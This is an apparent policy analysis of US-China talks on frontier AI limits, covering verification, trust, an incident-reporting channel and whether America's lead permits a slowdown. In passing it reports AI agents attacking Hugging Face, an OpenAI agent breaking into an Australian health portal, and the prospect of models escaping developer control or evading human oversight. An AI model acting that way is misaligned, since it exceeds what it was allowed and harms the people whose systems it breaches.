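No offer so far meets all five conditions. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes close, since it sets numerical thresholds on training and checks compliance by tracking AI chips, but a research institute wrote it and no government has adopted it. Amodei's September proposal came from a company chief who can't bind the United States, and he paired it with tighter controls on Chinese chips. Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons was specific, reciprocal and made by leaders who could carry it out, but neither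 side can verify the other's compliance, and neither probably had to give up much.

Many hawks think the third condition is impossible to meet. Dodge and Hochberg write that a single model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory", and that computing time can't be inspected or capped. (They note that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote that part of the paper.) They are right about uses, which is a good reason not to base a treaty on what people do with models. But their claim about computing fits badly with their own policy of denying China advanced chips, cloud access and the chips already in circulation. A government that can track chips well enough to keep them out of China can already do part of the counting a treaty would need. They could answer that stopping a shipment at a border is easier than counting the chips in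 a rival's data centres, and they admit that today's controls leak badly. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* disputes the view that monitoring is unworkable, which it notes is also held by some people who favour a slowdown.

McGuire says that nobody could verify an agreement now, but that if America's lead grew large enough, Beijing would comply for fear of "detection and reprisal" by superior American models. So he expects detection to become possible. If he is right, Washington could work on detection before its lead grows, and ask Beijing about an agreement in the meantime.

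### China's record of keeping its word

Hawks' favourite example is the 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft. That September, Xi and President Obama each promised that their governments would not conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for their companies' benefit. Washington had been preparing sanctions on Chinese firms in the weeks before. The following June the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen steeply, but that the fall had begun in 2014, before the pledge. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later the Justice Department charged two men, whom it linked to Chinese state security, over a hacking campaign against technology companies.

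The pledge, backed by a threat of sanctions, probably reduced commercial hacking for a year or two, then lost its effect as relations turned into a trade war. Hawks can fairly call that a broken promise. But the pledge had no inspectors, and its terms were ambiguous because they didn't cover ordinary espionage, so whether a theft was a violation depended on why the hacker stole the file.

The hawks have other evidence. On the same visit Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but by 2018, according to the Pentagon, it had put missiles on them. In the trade deal of January 2020 Beijing promised to buy an extra 200 billion dollars of American exports over two years. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, calculated that it bought none of the extra, though the pandemic made the target harder to meet. Dodge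 and Hochberg complain that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses state power to escape the duties. But a 2018 study from the Cato Institute, which favours free trade, found that China had a reasonably good record of complying when it lost cases at the World Trade Organization. China has also announced no nuclear test since 1996, although it never ratified the test-ban treaty and American officials have suspected it of small secret tests.

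Inspection alone wouldn't fix this. Anyone could see the shortfall of 2020 and 2021 in the trade statistics, but it had few consequences. Dodge and Hochberg make the same point about the Treaty of Versailles, whose other parties knew Germany was violating it but lacked the will to act. An American offer should therefore specify the consequences of cheating as well as who checks for it.

Beijing also tends to break off contact over other disputes, which is a different risk from cheating. It cut off climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and in July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. An agreement to limit frontier AI would face the same risk.

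### Would Washington keep its side?

Chinese officials have evidence for making the same calculation about the United States. In 2018 President Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits. He has taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement twice. The World Trade Organization's appeals court hasn't functioned since 2019 because Washington blocked the appointment of its judges. On AI, the Biden administration gathered safety institutes from around the world in San Francisco in late 2024 and, as Geopolitechs points out, didn't invite China.

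The Iran case should worry a Chinese negotiator most, because the agreement was specific and inspectors were checking compliance, yet Washington still left. A president can make an agreement on his own authority, but his successor can drop it just as easily, and a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate. That makes the fifth condition hard for any American president to meet. The less Beijing trusts Washington to stay in a deal, the more likely it is to refuse one even if it sincerely wants an agreement. This doesn't excuse Chinese hacking, but it does make a refusal weaker evidence of bad faith.

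McGuire's own evidence raises a doubt about his plan to build up American strength before negotiating. If Chinese strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, a bigger American lead might make Beijing less willing to sign, although he expects the opposite.

### If nobody has asked, nobody knows

Saying that Chinese openness is untested doesn't show that Beijing would refuse. McGuire's forecast has to rest on the doctrine, the behaviour at past talks and the record of broken promises. Those are decent grounds for pessimism, but they are weaker than an actual refusal, and if the outcome is uncertain, there is something to learn by asking. The Center for American Progress, discussing the talks due in September 2026, concluded that it would be "far more foolish not to test that opening" than to try.

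Hawks answer that a failed test can do serious harm. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, by McBride and Thierer, gives two historical examples. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the main naval powers' battleships, and when Japan renounced it in 1934, the others had spent a decade planning their fleets around limits that Japan no longer accepted. After the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest germ-warfare programmes in history while other signatories kept to the rules. McBride and Thierer fear that rivals would likewise use American restraint on AI to catch up with or overtake the United States.

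Both examples concern the risks of signing an agreement, whereas an offer that Beijing refuses binds nobody. Japan also gave formal notice, and the limits ran until the end of 1936, so the others had two years' warning. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so it is a good argument against an unverified AI treaty but a much weaker one against a verified treaty. R Street supports talking, and the most dangerous outcome in its account is a signature followed by undetected cheating.

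The numbers in the table matter when Washington decides whether to sign after China says yes. If there is an 86 percent chance that China would keep the agreement, Washington would do well to sign even if being cheated would hurt it five times as much as a kept agreement would help it. At 12 percent, a kept agreement would have to help Washington more than seven times as much as being cheated would hurt it. The hawk in the last row is therefore consistent in refusing to sign, but refusing even to ask makes sense only if asking itself does some harm.

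The main risk in making Beijing an offer is probably delay. Beijing could answer with a counter-offer, ask for a working group and use the talks as a reason for Washington to hold off on new chip controls. McGuire proposes keeping export controls out of the dialogue and tightening them while it runs. That would remove most of the harm from delay, but Beijing would see the offer as less reciprocal. Washington could instead put a deadline on the offer and leave existing controls unchanged until Beijing replies. It could also start with a small cap lasting a few months, which either side could leave if inspectors were turned away. A small cap would be easier to accept, so Beijing's agreement would be weaker evidence of openness, but if Washington were wrong about Beijing, it would lose months instead of years.

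## What happened when the two governments talked about AI?

Officials can offer more in a private meeting than in a UN speech, so if either government has made a serious offer on AI, it most likely did so in the direct talks. American and Chinese officials or presidents discussed AI in person at least seven times between May 2024 and November 2026. They agreed on a statement about nuclear weapons, a new series of talks, an emergency line and, according to the American account, a principle for military AI.

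### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi decided to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held the only session of that series in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Chinese side did want to talk about chips, but the common account of American technical experts facing Chinese diplomats exaggerates the mismatch. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, a State Department envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. Both knew the subject well, but they were policy officials. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side and brought colleagues from the science and industry ministries and from the internet regulator, which checks Chinese models before release. Both delegations could therefore have compared testing methods, although Beijing had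 chosen a diplomat responsible for relations with Washington to lead its side.

The Americans described their approach to AI safety and raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation protested American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology. American officials had told reporters beforehand that they wouldn't negotiate over those restrictions. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for another session, and neither side had made a proposal specific enough for the other to accept or reject. Neither government has explained why no second round followed, so it's hard to blame only one of them.

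The talks on nuclear weapons went better. Washington had committed itself in 2022 to keeping a human "in the loop" for any decision to use them, and in early May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar commitment. Beijing did so six months later, when Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their own accounts of the meeting. Beijing had been the reluctant party, and it agreed after Washington had asked for something specific. This gives some support to advocates who want Washington to ask about limits too, though a promise about nuclear launches is much easier to make than a promise to slow an industry.

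### Two years without official talks, and a new start in Beijing

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out that the two governments held no official AI talks for more than two years after Geneva. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, Xi named AI among several areas with good prospects for cooperation, but neither government followed up with a meeting.

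When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two presidents agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue, which ended the gap in talks, at least on paper. They also agreed to set up a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets that phrase as a sign that both sides wanted to keep AI, advanced chips and export controls out of trade talks.

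Beijing had been keener than Washington to put the AI dialogue on record, but it was much less forthcoming about what the talks were for. Xiao wrote in early September that her government had yet to state publicly a clear agenda or specific objectives, which she thought left the Americans to shape much of what people proposed for the talks. Her criticism carries more weight because she is on the Chinese side and generally defends Chinese policy. In almost four months, Beijing had not said that it wanted to discuss limits on frontier AI, which suggests that it was not eager to do so.

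Both governments made dialogue harder over the summer. Xiao cites Bessent's suggestion of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, which China's Ministry of Commerce condemned. She also cites a Chinese vulnerability database's claim to have found a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. She advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue.

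### New York and Washington, September 2026

On 24 September a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during their eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He meant the first under that mechanism, since they had discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent was his American counterpart. So Beijing and Washington had moved the subject from diplomats and technology officials to the officials who negotiate tariffs.

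Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the economic officials who met in New York discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel. So at level 2 of the ladder, an American official pressed for an agreement and his Chinese counterparts accepted one. This contradicts the claim that Washington is the main obstacle, if that claim is meant to cover every kind of coordination.

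Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. In the White House talks he said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other" and should work together to prevent its misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. "Guard against each other" is probably a complaint about export controls, phrased more politely than the Chinese delegation's in Geneva. Trump said they should continue their dialogue on AI and trade. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* contrasts Trump's repeated dismissal of fears about AI with Xi's statement that the technology must develop under human control.

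Each government published its own list of results. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces the White House wording, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' sentences on AI side by side.

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese release |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
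| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Scope | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents |
| What to call the technology | The two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Lists no such agreement |

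The two lists match on every substantive point. Both use the phrase "next exchange", which suggests that the two governments counted the New York session as the first.

The two governments use different names for the technology. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" his new term, "superintelligence", Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), and Beijing kept writing "AI". The difference could matter for the channel. Outside the Trump administration, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any person. If an official read "SI incidents" in that sense, no incident would qualify for the channel, because no such system exists. The administration uses the term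 for AI in general, so a written definition of an incident would remove the problem.

Neither text defines one. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also reports that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", though this is not one of the eight outcomes.

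CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Even hawks like Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who doubts that Beijing would keep a limit, do not object to level 2. VOA reported that he told a panel these limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear, and that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

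### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent spoke on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit group that promotes contact between the two countries. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying that Washington had "begun that important work". But more than six weeks after the two countries had agreed on the incident channel, he still described it as something they were setting up. Before leaving for China, he said that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

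Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump. Three days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, the kind of timing Xiao had warned against. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* interprets Xi's unusual warmth, which included a hug at the airport, as an attempt to keep the chip dispute from getting worse.

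The main news on AI came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. His description of the agreement changed as he spoke. AsiaOne quotes him first applying the rule to "any military decisions that SI makes", then, in the same sentence, ruling out autonomy for "major military actions". A little later he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

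Those are very different commitments. Many warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly, and a rule about "any military decisions" would seem to forbid them. A rule about starting major operations would allow those guns, but it would also allow a commander to start a war personally and then leave the choice of targets to software. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports the understanding but wants governments to define which decisions must stay in human hands. Without clear limits, he told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

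The Chinese readout doesn't confirm Bessent's account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only Xi's general call for coordination on AI safety and for human control, and doesn't mention military decisions. It presents the call as Xi's own view, though it describes other points, such as drafting an action plan for the relationship, as agreed by both sides. Xi had already called for human control at the Shanghai conference in July, so he would probably have repeated it in Shenzhen whether or not he made a deal with Trump. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement.

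Bessent may have described a real understanding that Beijing didn't want to publish, or he may have presented a general remark as an agreement. The evidence for the broader principle is weaker than for the narrow nuclear one, because it is one participant's televised recollection of Shenzhen, whereas readers could compare two official texts after Lima.

It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November. VOA had expected the next round around or during the Asia-Pacific summit, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described it as still due on the 17th. Xinhua's report on the presidents' meeting and Bessent's remarks afterwards don't mention a separate session. The two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,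 tech disputes linger* reports that the Chinese commerce ministry did announce the Board of Trade's first meeting, held by video on 13 November. If an AI session took place, Beijing publicised it less than this meeting about farm goods and tariffs.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in mid-December, at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. Officials have left two trade issues for that meeting, tariff cuts on about 30 billion dollars of goods from each side and the future of a truce that expires on 10 January. Neither government has announced an AI item. The incident channel would be an obvious one, since the two sides will have had almost three months to work out its rules.

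### How the rounds score

The table scores each round against the five conditions for a serious test.

| Round and result | Specific | Reciprocal | Verifiable | Costly to accept | Able to deliver | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024: exchange of views | No | Yes | No | No | No, officials only | 2, for one day |
| Lima, November 2024: human control of nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 1 |
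| Beijing, May 2026: promise of a dialogue | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not yet on the ladder |
| Washington, September 2026: dialogue and incident channel | Partly | Yes | Partly | Only when someone uses it | Yes | 2, on paper |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: humans in military decisions, by Bessent's account | No | Yes | No | Depends on the definition | Yes | 1 |

The New York session is in the Washington row because it prepared that result. The Beijing promise counts as verifiable only because anyone can see whether officials meet. Whether Shenzhen required the governments to give up something they want depends on which of Bessent's versions the presidents had in mind. Liao says the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, so a strict rule would make it give up something it wants. The same is probably true of the American military.

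Neither government gave up anything by agreeing to the incident channel, but either would by using it. If Beijing warned Washington that a Chinese model had escaped its developers' control, it would reveal what the model could do and embarrass a national champion. Washington would face similar consequences if it reported an American model. A government that sent such a warning when it could have kept quiet would show its intentions more clearly than by signing several declarations.

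No published account of these meetings shows either government proposing a limit on frontier development. One might have done so privately, but if Trump had refused a Chinese offer, Chinese officials would have had a strong reason to publicise the refusal. At the Asia-Pacific summit Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he also said that "we have to be careful" with it. His negotiators are unlikely to have been offering a limit that same week.

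So the talks give no direct evidence about levels 4 and 5. They show that both governments accept level 2 in principle, and that work on it has stalled over details such as thresholds and staff, which neither side has publicly refused to settle. At level 2, a lack of officials and rules may be a bigger obstacle than either president.

### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, has proposed a way to use the dialogue without a binding agreement. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls it "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce risks at home for its own security, and the two would use the talks to help each other do it better. He doubts that binding agreements with strong enforcement are possible now and treats them as a bonus.

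Sheehan's most concrete suggestion is that the two sides share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. This is risky because a good test for a dangerous ability can help someone develop it. He would share only what improves safety far more than capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If technical exchanges look too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's system of registering and testing models without copying its censorship.

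Sheehan doesn't expect either side to trust the other's promises. If a Chinese official says that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously", the Americans can't take his word for it. But a long technical conversation usually reveals whether the other side has thought hard about the problem, because it's difficult to improvise detailed answers about how to test a model for deception. Such a conversation is only evidence of competence, since a government could understand a danger perfectly and still refuse to slow down.

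Sheehan insists on keeping the dialogue separate from export controls. If Chinese officials only want to trade safety measures for chips, he says, the Americans should walk away, because a half-hearted concession won't make a complex system safe. That is a good argument about testing, which depends on the effort of people whom no foreigner can supervise. It applies less well to a cap on training, because if inspectors can count the chips, it matters little why Beijing accepted the cap. His rule suits level 3, but governments trying to reach level 5 might have to drop it, since a concession on chips may be the strongest inducement Washington has.

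To test his approach, each side could bring to the next session one method for detecting a dangerous ability and the results of using it on one of its own models. If one delegation brought only general principles, the other would learn something from that too.

### Making the incident channel work

The two governments need to decide which incidents would trigger use of the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that one trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, and would quickly refer anything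 involving nuclear command systems to the two leaders.

The reporting threshold determines how much the channel can reveal. The July attack on Hugging Face would count under Triolo's definition, but probably not under a strict reading of Chan's. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government's health data portals, but that wouldn't trigger a warning under Triolo's definition because the portal was in neither the United States nor China. With a high threshold, years would pass without a report, and neither government could tell whether the other was hiding incidents or had none to report. A low threshold would produce regular reports, which each side could compare with what later becomes public.

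That comparison would favour Beijing. American companies, journalists and courts reveal many AI failures, so Chinese officials would often discover that Washington had kept quiet. Americans would be much less likely to catch a Chinese omission. Hawks could reasonably ask for more, such as a detailed account from each government of one past incident it hasn't disclosed.

The channel also needs a deadline. Bessent has promised "prompt" warnings, but neither government has publicly said how many hours that means. In the July case, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the 16th, and OpenAI says it worked out only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. A 72-hour deadline counted from the attack would have passed before anyone knew what to report, so the count would have to start when a developer or government identifies the cause.

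Triolo points out that governments can pass on only what companies tell them, so each country would first need to require its main AI companies to report serious incidents. China already makes network operators report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The United States has no comparable federal rule for AI developers. California gives developers 15 days to report in most cases, and New York will give them 72 hours from January 2027. Washington couldn't be sure of meeting a 72-hour deadline if it proposed one to Beijing today. A federal reporting rule would fix that without needing China's consent.

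An AI channel would also be of little use if either side did not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. The rules should therefore set a deadline for replying as well as for warning, and the two governments could hold a drill before they need the channel. Triolo expects it to require dedicated technical staff, perhaps inside existing safety institutes. Xiao suggests an easier first step, in which the relevant agencies on each side name emergency contact points. As of mid-November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

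## Do America's lead and its chip controls make its choice the decisive one?

The direct talks have produced no proposal to limit frontier AI, but Washington might not need one. If American developers are far enough ahead, and Chinese developers depend on following them, the United States could slow the frontier by slowing its own companies. Its choice would then matter more than anything Beijing signs. This depends on the size of the lead and on what Chinese developers would do while the Americans slowed down.

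### How far ahead is the United States?

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites this figure but adds two months to the American lead, because Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often hold their best models back for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

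The gap also varies by area, and Chinese models seem to come closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs software with little human help. That may be the most worrying area, because a model that codes well can help build its successor or break into other people's computers. The lead that matters for safety may therefore be shorter than the seven-month average.

The American advantage is larger in computing power, but its size depends on what is counted. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese labs, even including what the Chinese rent abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from 2 December 2026, compares everything installed in the United States with everything Chinese firms can use, and estimates a ratio of six or seven to one for 2027. The UN panel's figures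 for the largest AI supercomputers, an American share of 75 percent and a Chinese share of 15 percent, give a ratio of five to one.

Based on how AI abilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP thinks a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation lets Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observes.

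### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) sets out the most prominent plan for using this lead. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. He says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second reason is the July attack on Hugging Face. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

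He doesn't want to halt training. By pacing he means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Now, he writes, "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

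1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

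Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Stan reports that he wants Washington to forbid companies to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them. He would also have officials pursue smugglers and clamp down on Chinese firms' remote use of foreign data centres. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. He justifies these measures by warning that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger", but he also says that global pacing will require cooperation with China, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a conspiracy, and Beijing's spokesman avoided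 the question of pace.

So Amodei would slow AI development within the limits of America's lead, protect that lead with export controls, and seek a deal with Beijing from that position. He keeps to this plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published on 30 November. There he proposes principles for American legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models would build their successors without people. He restates the third step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

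### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose American developers, working at full speed, would reach some dangerous ability in month 6, and Chinese developers, 7 months behind, would reach it in month 13. If the Americans delayed by a year, they would reach it in month 18, 5 months after the Chinese. The longest they could delay without the Chinese getting there first is 7 months, the size of their lead.

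The same holds at any speed. Suppose the Americans lead by *L* months and slow to a fraction *f* of full speed while the Chinese carry on as before. The gap shrinks by 1 − *f* months every month, so the lead lasts *L*/(1 − *f*) months. In that time the Americans make *fL*/(1 − *f*) months' worth of normal progress. The difference between the two is the delay they gain, and it always equals *L*.

| Lead | American speed | Lead lasts | Delay gained |
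|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | half | 8 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | three quarters | 28 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | half | 14 months | 7 months |
| 9 months | half | 18 months | 9 months |
| 13 months | half | 26 months | 13 months |

A gentler slowdown keeps the Americans ahead for longer, but it doesn't give them more time in total. Today's lead of 7 to 9 months is too short for the year or two of delay that Amodei wants, so his plan needs China's agreement unless something else slows the Chinese. It's probably no coincidence that Anthropic argued in May for a lead of 12 to 24 months, the same length as the delay its chief executive now wants.

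The calculation assumes that American and Chinese labs advance equally fast at full speed. A fairly steady lag of seven months would support that, though NDTV reports that China has continuously narrowed the gap. Recursive self-improvement could instead have made American labs faster. If it has doubled their speed since the summer and Chinese labs haven't yet benefited, the Americans could return to their old speed and keep their lead indefinitely. Rhodium Group describes the underlying disagreement as whether full recursive self-improvement gives the front-runner a decisive lead or has gradual effects.

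People who think a year or two is too short have an even stronger reason to want a deal. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Under this plan, if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

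A pause of this kind would be a credible signal, because Washington would permanently give up a month of its lead for every month of talks. On the figures above, Washington would have about seven months to find out whether Beijing would agree. The two governments took almost six months to get from the November 2023 summit in California to a single day of talks in Geneva.

### What changes if Chinese developers copy

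All this assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American developers slowed down. *America First* raised the possibility that they wouldn't but gave no estimate, and ChinaTalk provides one. ChinaTalk prefers to call the way Chinese labs benefit from American progress "drafting", after the cycling term for riding behind the leader to face less wind. Chinese labs can train on American models' output, but they can also buy older training data cheaply, read about methods that already work, or steal secrets.

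IFP's figures imply that Chinese labs would be 13 months behind if they relied on their own work, and that copying cuts this gap in half, to 6.5 months. When American labs slow down, Chinese labs continue their own work at full speed but have less and less new work to copy. They can't overtake until their own work has made up the full 13 months, so the Americans can delay by up to 13 months instead of 6.5. In general, if copying closes a share *s* of the gap, a lead of *L* months allows a delay of up to *L*/(1 − *s*) months.

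In the earlier example, Chinese developers working alone would reach the dangerous ability in month 19. The Americans could postpone it by a year, to month 18, and still arrive first, but a two-year delay would need China's cooperation. ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with an American lead than many people think, and that this strengthens the case for the United States regulating on its own.

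Copying may instead shorten the gap between American and Chinese models by a fixed 6.5 months, rather than by half, as long as there is something left to copy. Chinese models would then draw level after 6.5 months of American delay and stay level until the delay reached 13 months. During that time American companies would still set the pace, because nobody could copy past them, but the United States would have no lead, which an advocate might accept and a hawk would consider a defeat.

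How the Americans slow down matters too. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives American labs a 13-month lead, each of its four doublings accounts for a little over three months. A rule that halved the labs' computing power would therefore shorten their lead once, by about three months, and would not permanently halve their speed. ChinaTalk presents this as good news, since even a deep cut leaves the United States ahead. But halving computing power would also delay dangerous abilities by only about three months.

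The weakest number here is the share of Chinese progress that comes from copying. IFP calibrated its estimate on scarce evidence, such as experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and other estimates vary a lot. Chinese labs might also do more of their own research once there was less to copy, and so speed up just as the Americans slowed down.

Most of the public evidence of copying comes from American accusations. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed some 16 million exchanges with its models by Chinese companies, about 13 million of them by MiniMax, mainly for agentic coding. In September it accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges, and Moonshot of routing nearly 300,000 user requests through Claude and passing off the answers as its own. That month the FBI and two other American agencies called such efforts "aggressive, malicious", according to KPBS. Chinese officials call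 the claims groundless. The commerce ministry says that many AI companies use distillation, which is true but doesn't answer the charge that Chinese firms used it without permission.

Anthropic competes with these companies and wants the government to act against them. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic was already urging tighter export controls, arguing that distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap. That is no reason to think the numbers are false, but a count of exchanges measures only how much someone copied, not how much the copying helped.

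American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that copiers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, the gap should widen from 6.5 months towards 13, which would give American developers a longer lead while they slowed down. The limit on their delay would stay at about 13 months, because it depends on how fast Chinese labs can work by themselves.

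### What the side behind stands to gain

Hawks argue that Beijing's openness may disappear once China catches up with America, because the country that is behind gains from any limit on the country that is ahead. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, in the opinion newsletter The Dossier, compares a pacing deal with China to the Paris climate agreement, under which America promised early cuts while China could let its emissions grow until about 2030.

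The newsletter is wrong that China then did nothing, since China built more wind and solar power than any other country. But the comparison is still useful, because countries that considered themselves behind asked for more room in Paris and got it. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for the same on AI, for example a ceiling that lets China catch up before it has to stop.

An example with invented numbers shows when a government would prefer a limit to a race. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to either government, losing is worth 0, and a fair limit is worth 0.5 to each. Suppose also that an unlimited race has a 30 percent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A government that thinks it would win with probability *p* if there were no disaster can expect 0.7*p* from racing, so it prefers the limit as long as *p* is below about 71 percent.

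If both governments think America has an 80 percent chance of winning, China wants the limit and America doesn't. If the race is even, both want it. If China's chances rise above 71 percent, Beijing no longer does. So the hawks are right that Chinese openness could end, but in this example it ends when China is well ahead, and before that both governments would sign across a wide range of odds. With no risk of disaster, both would sign only if the race were exactly even. How long Chinese openness would last therefore depends on how much Beijing fears AI, as well as on how far behind it is.

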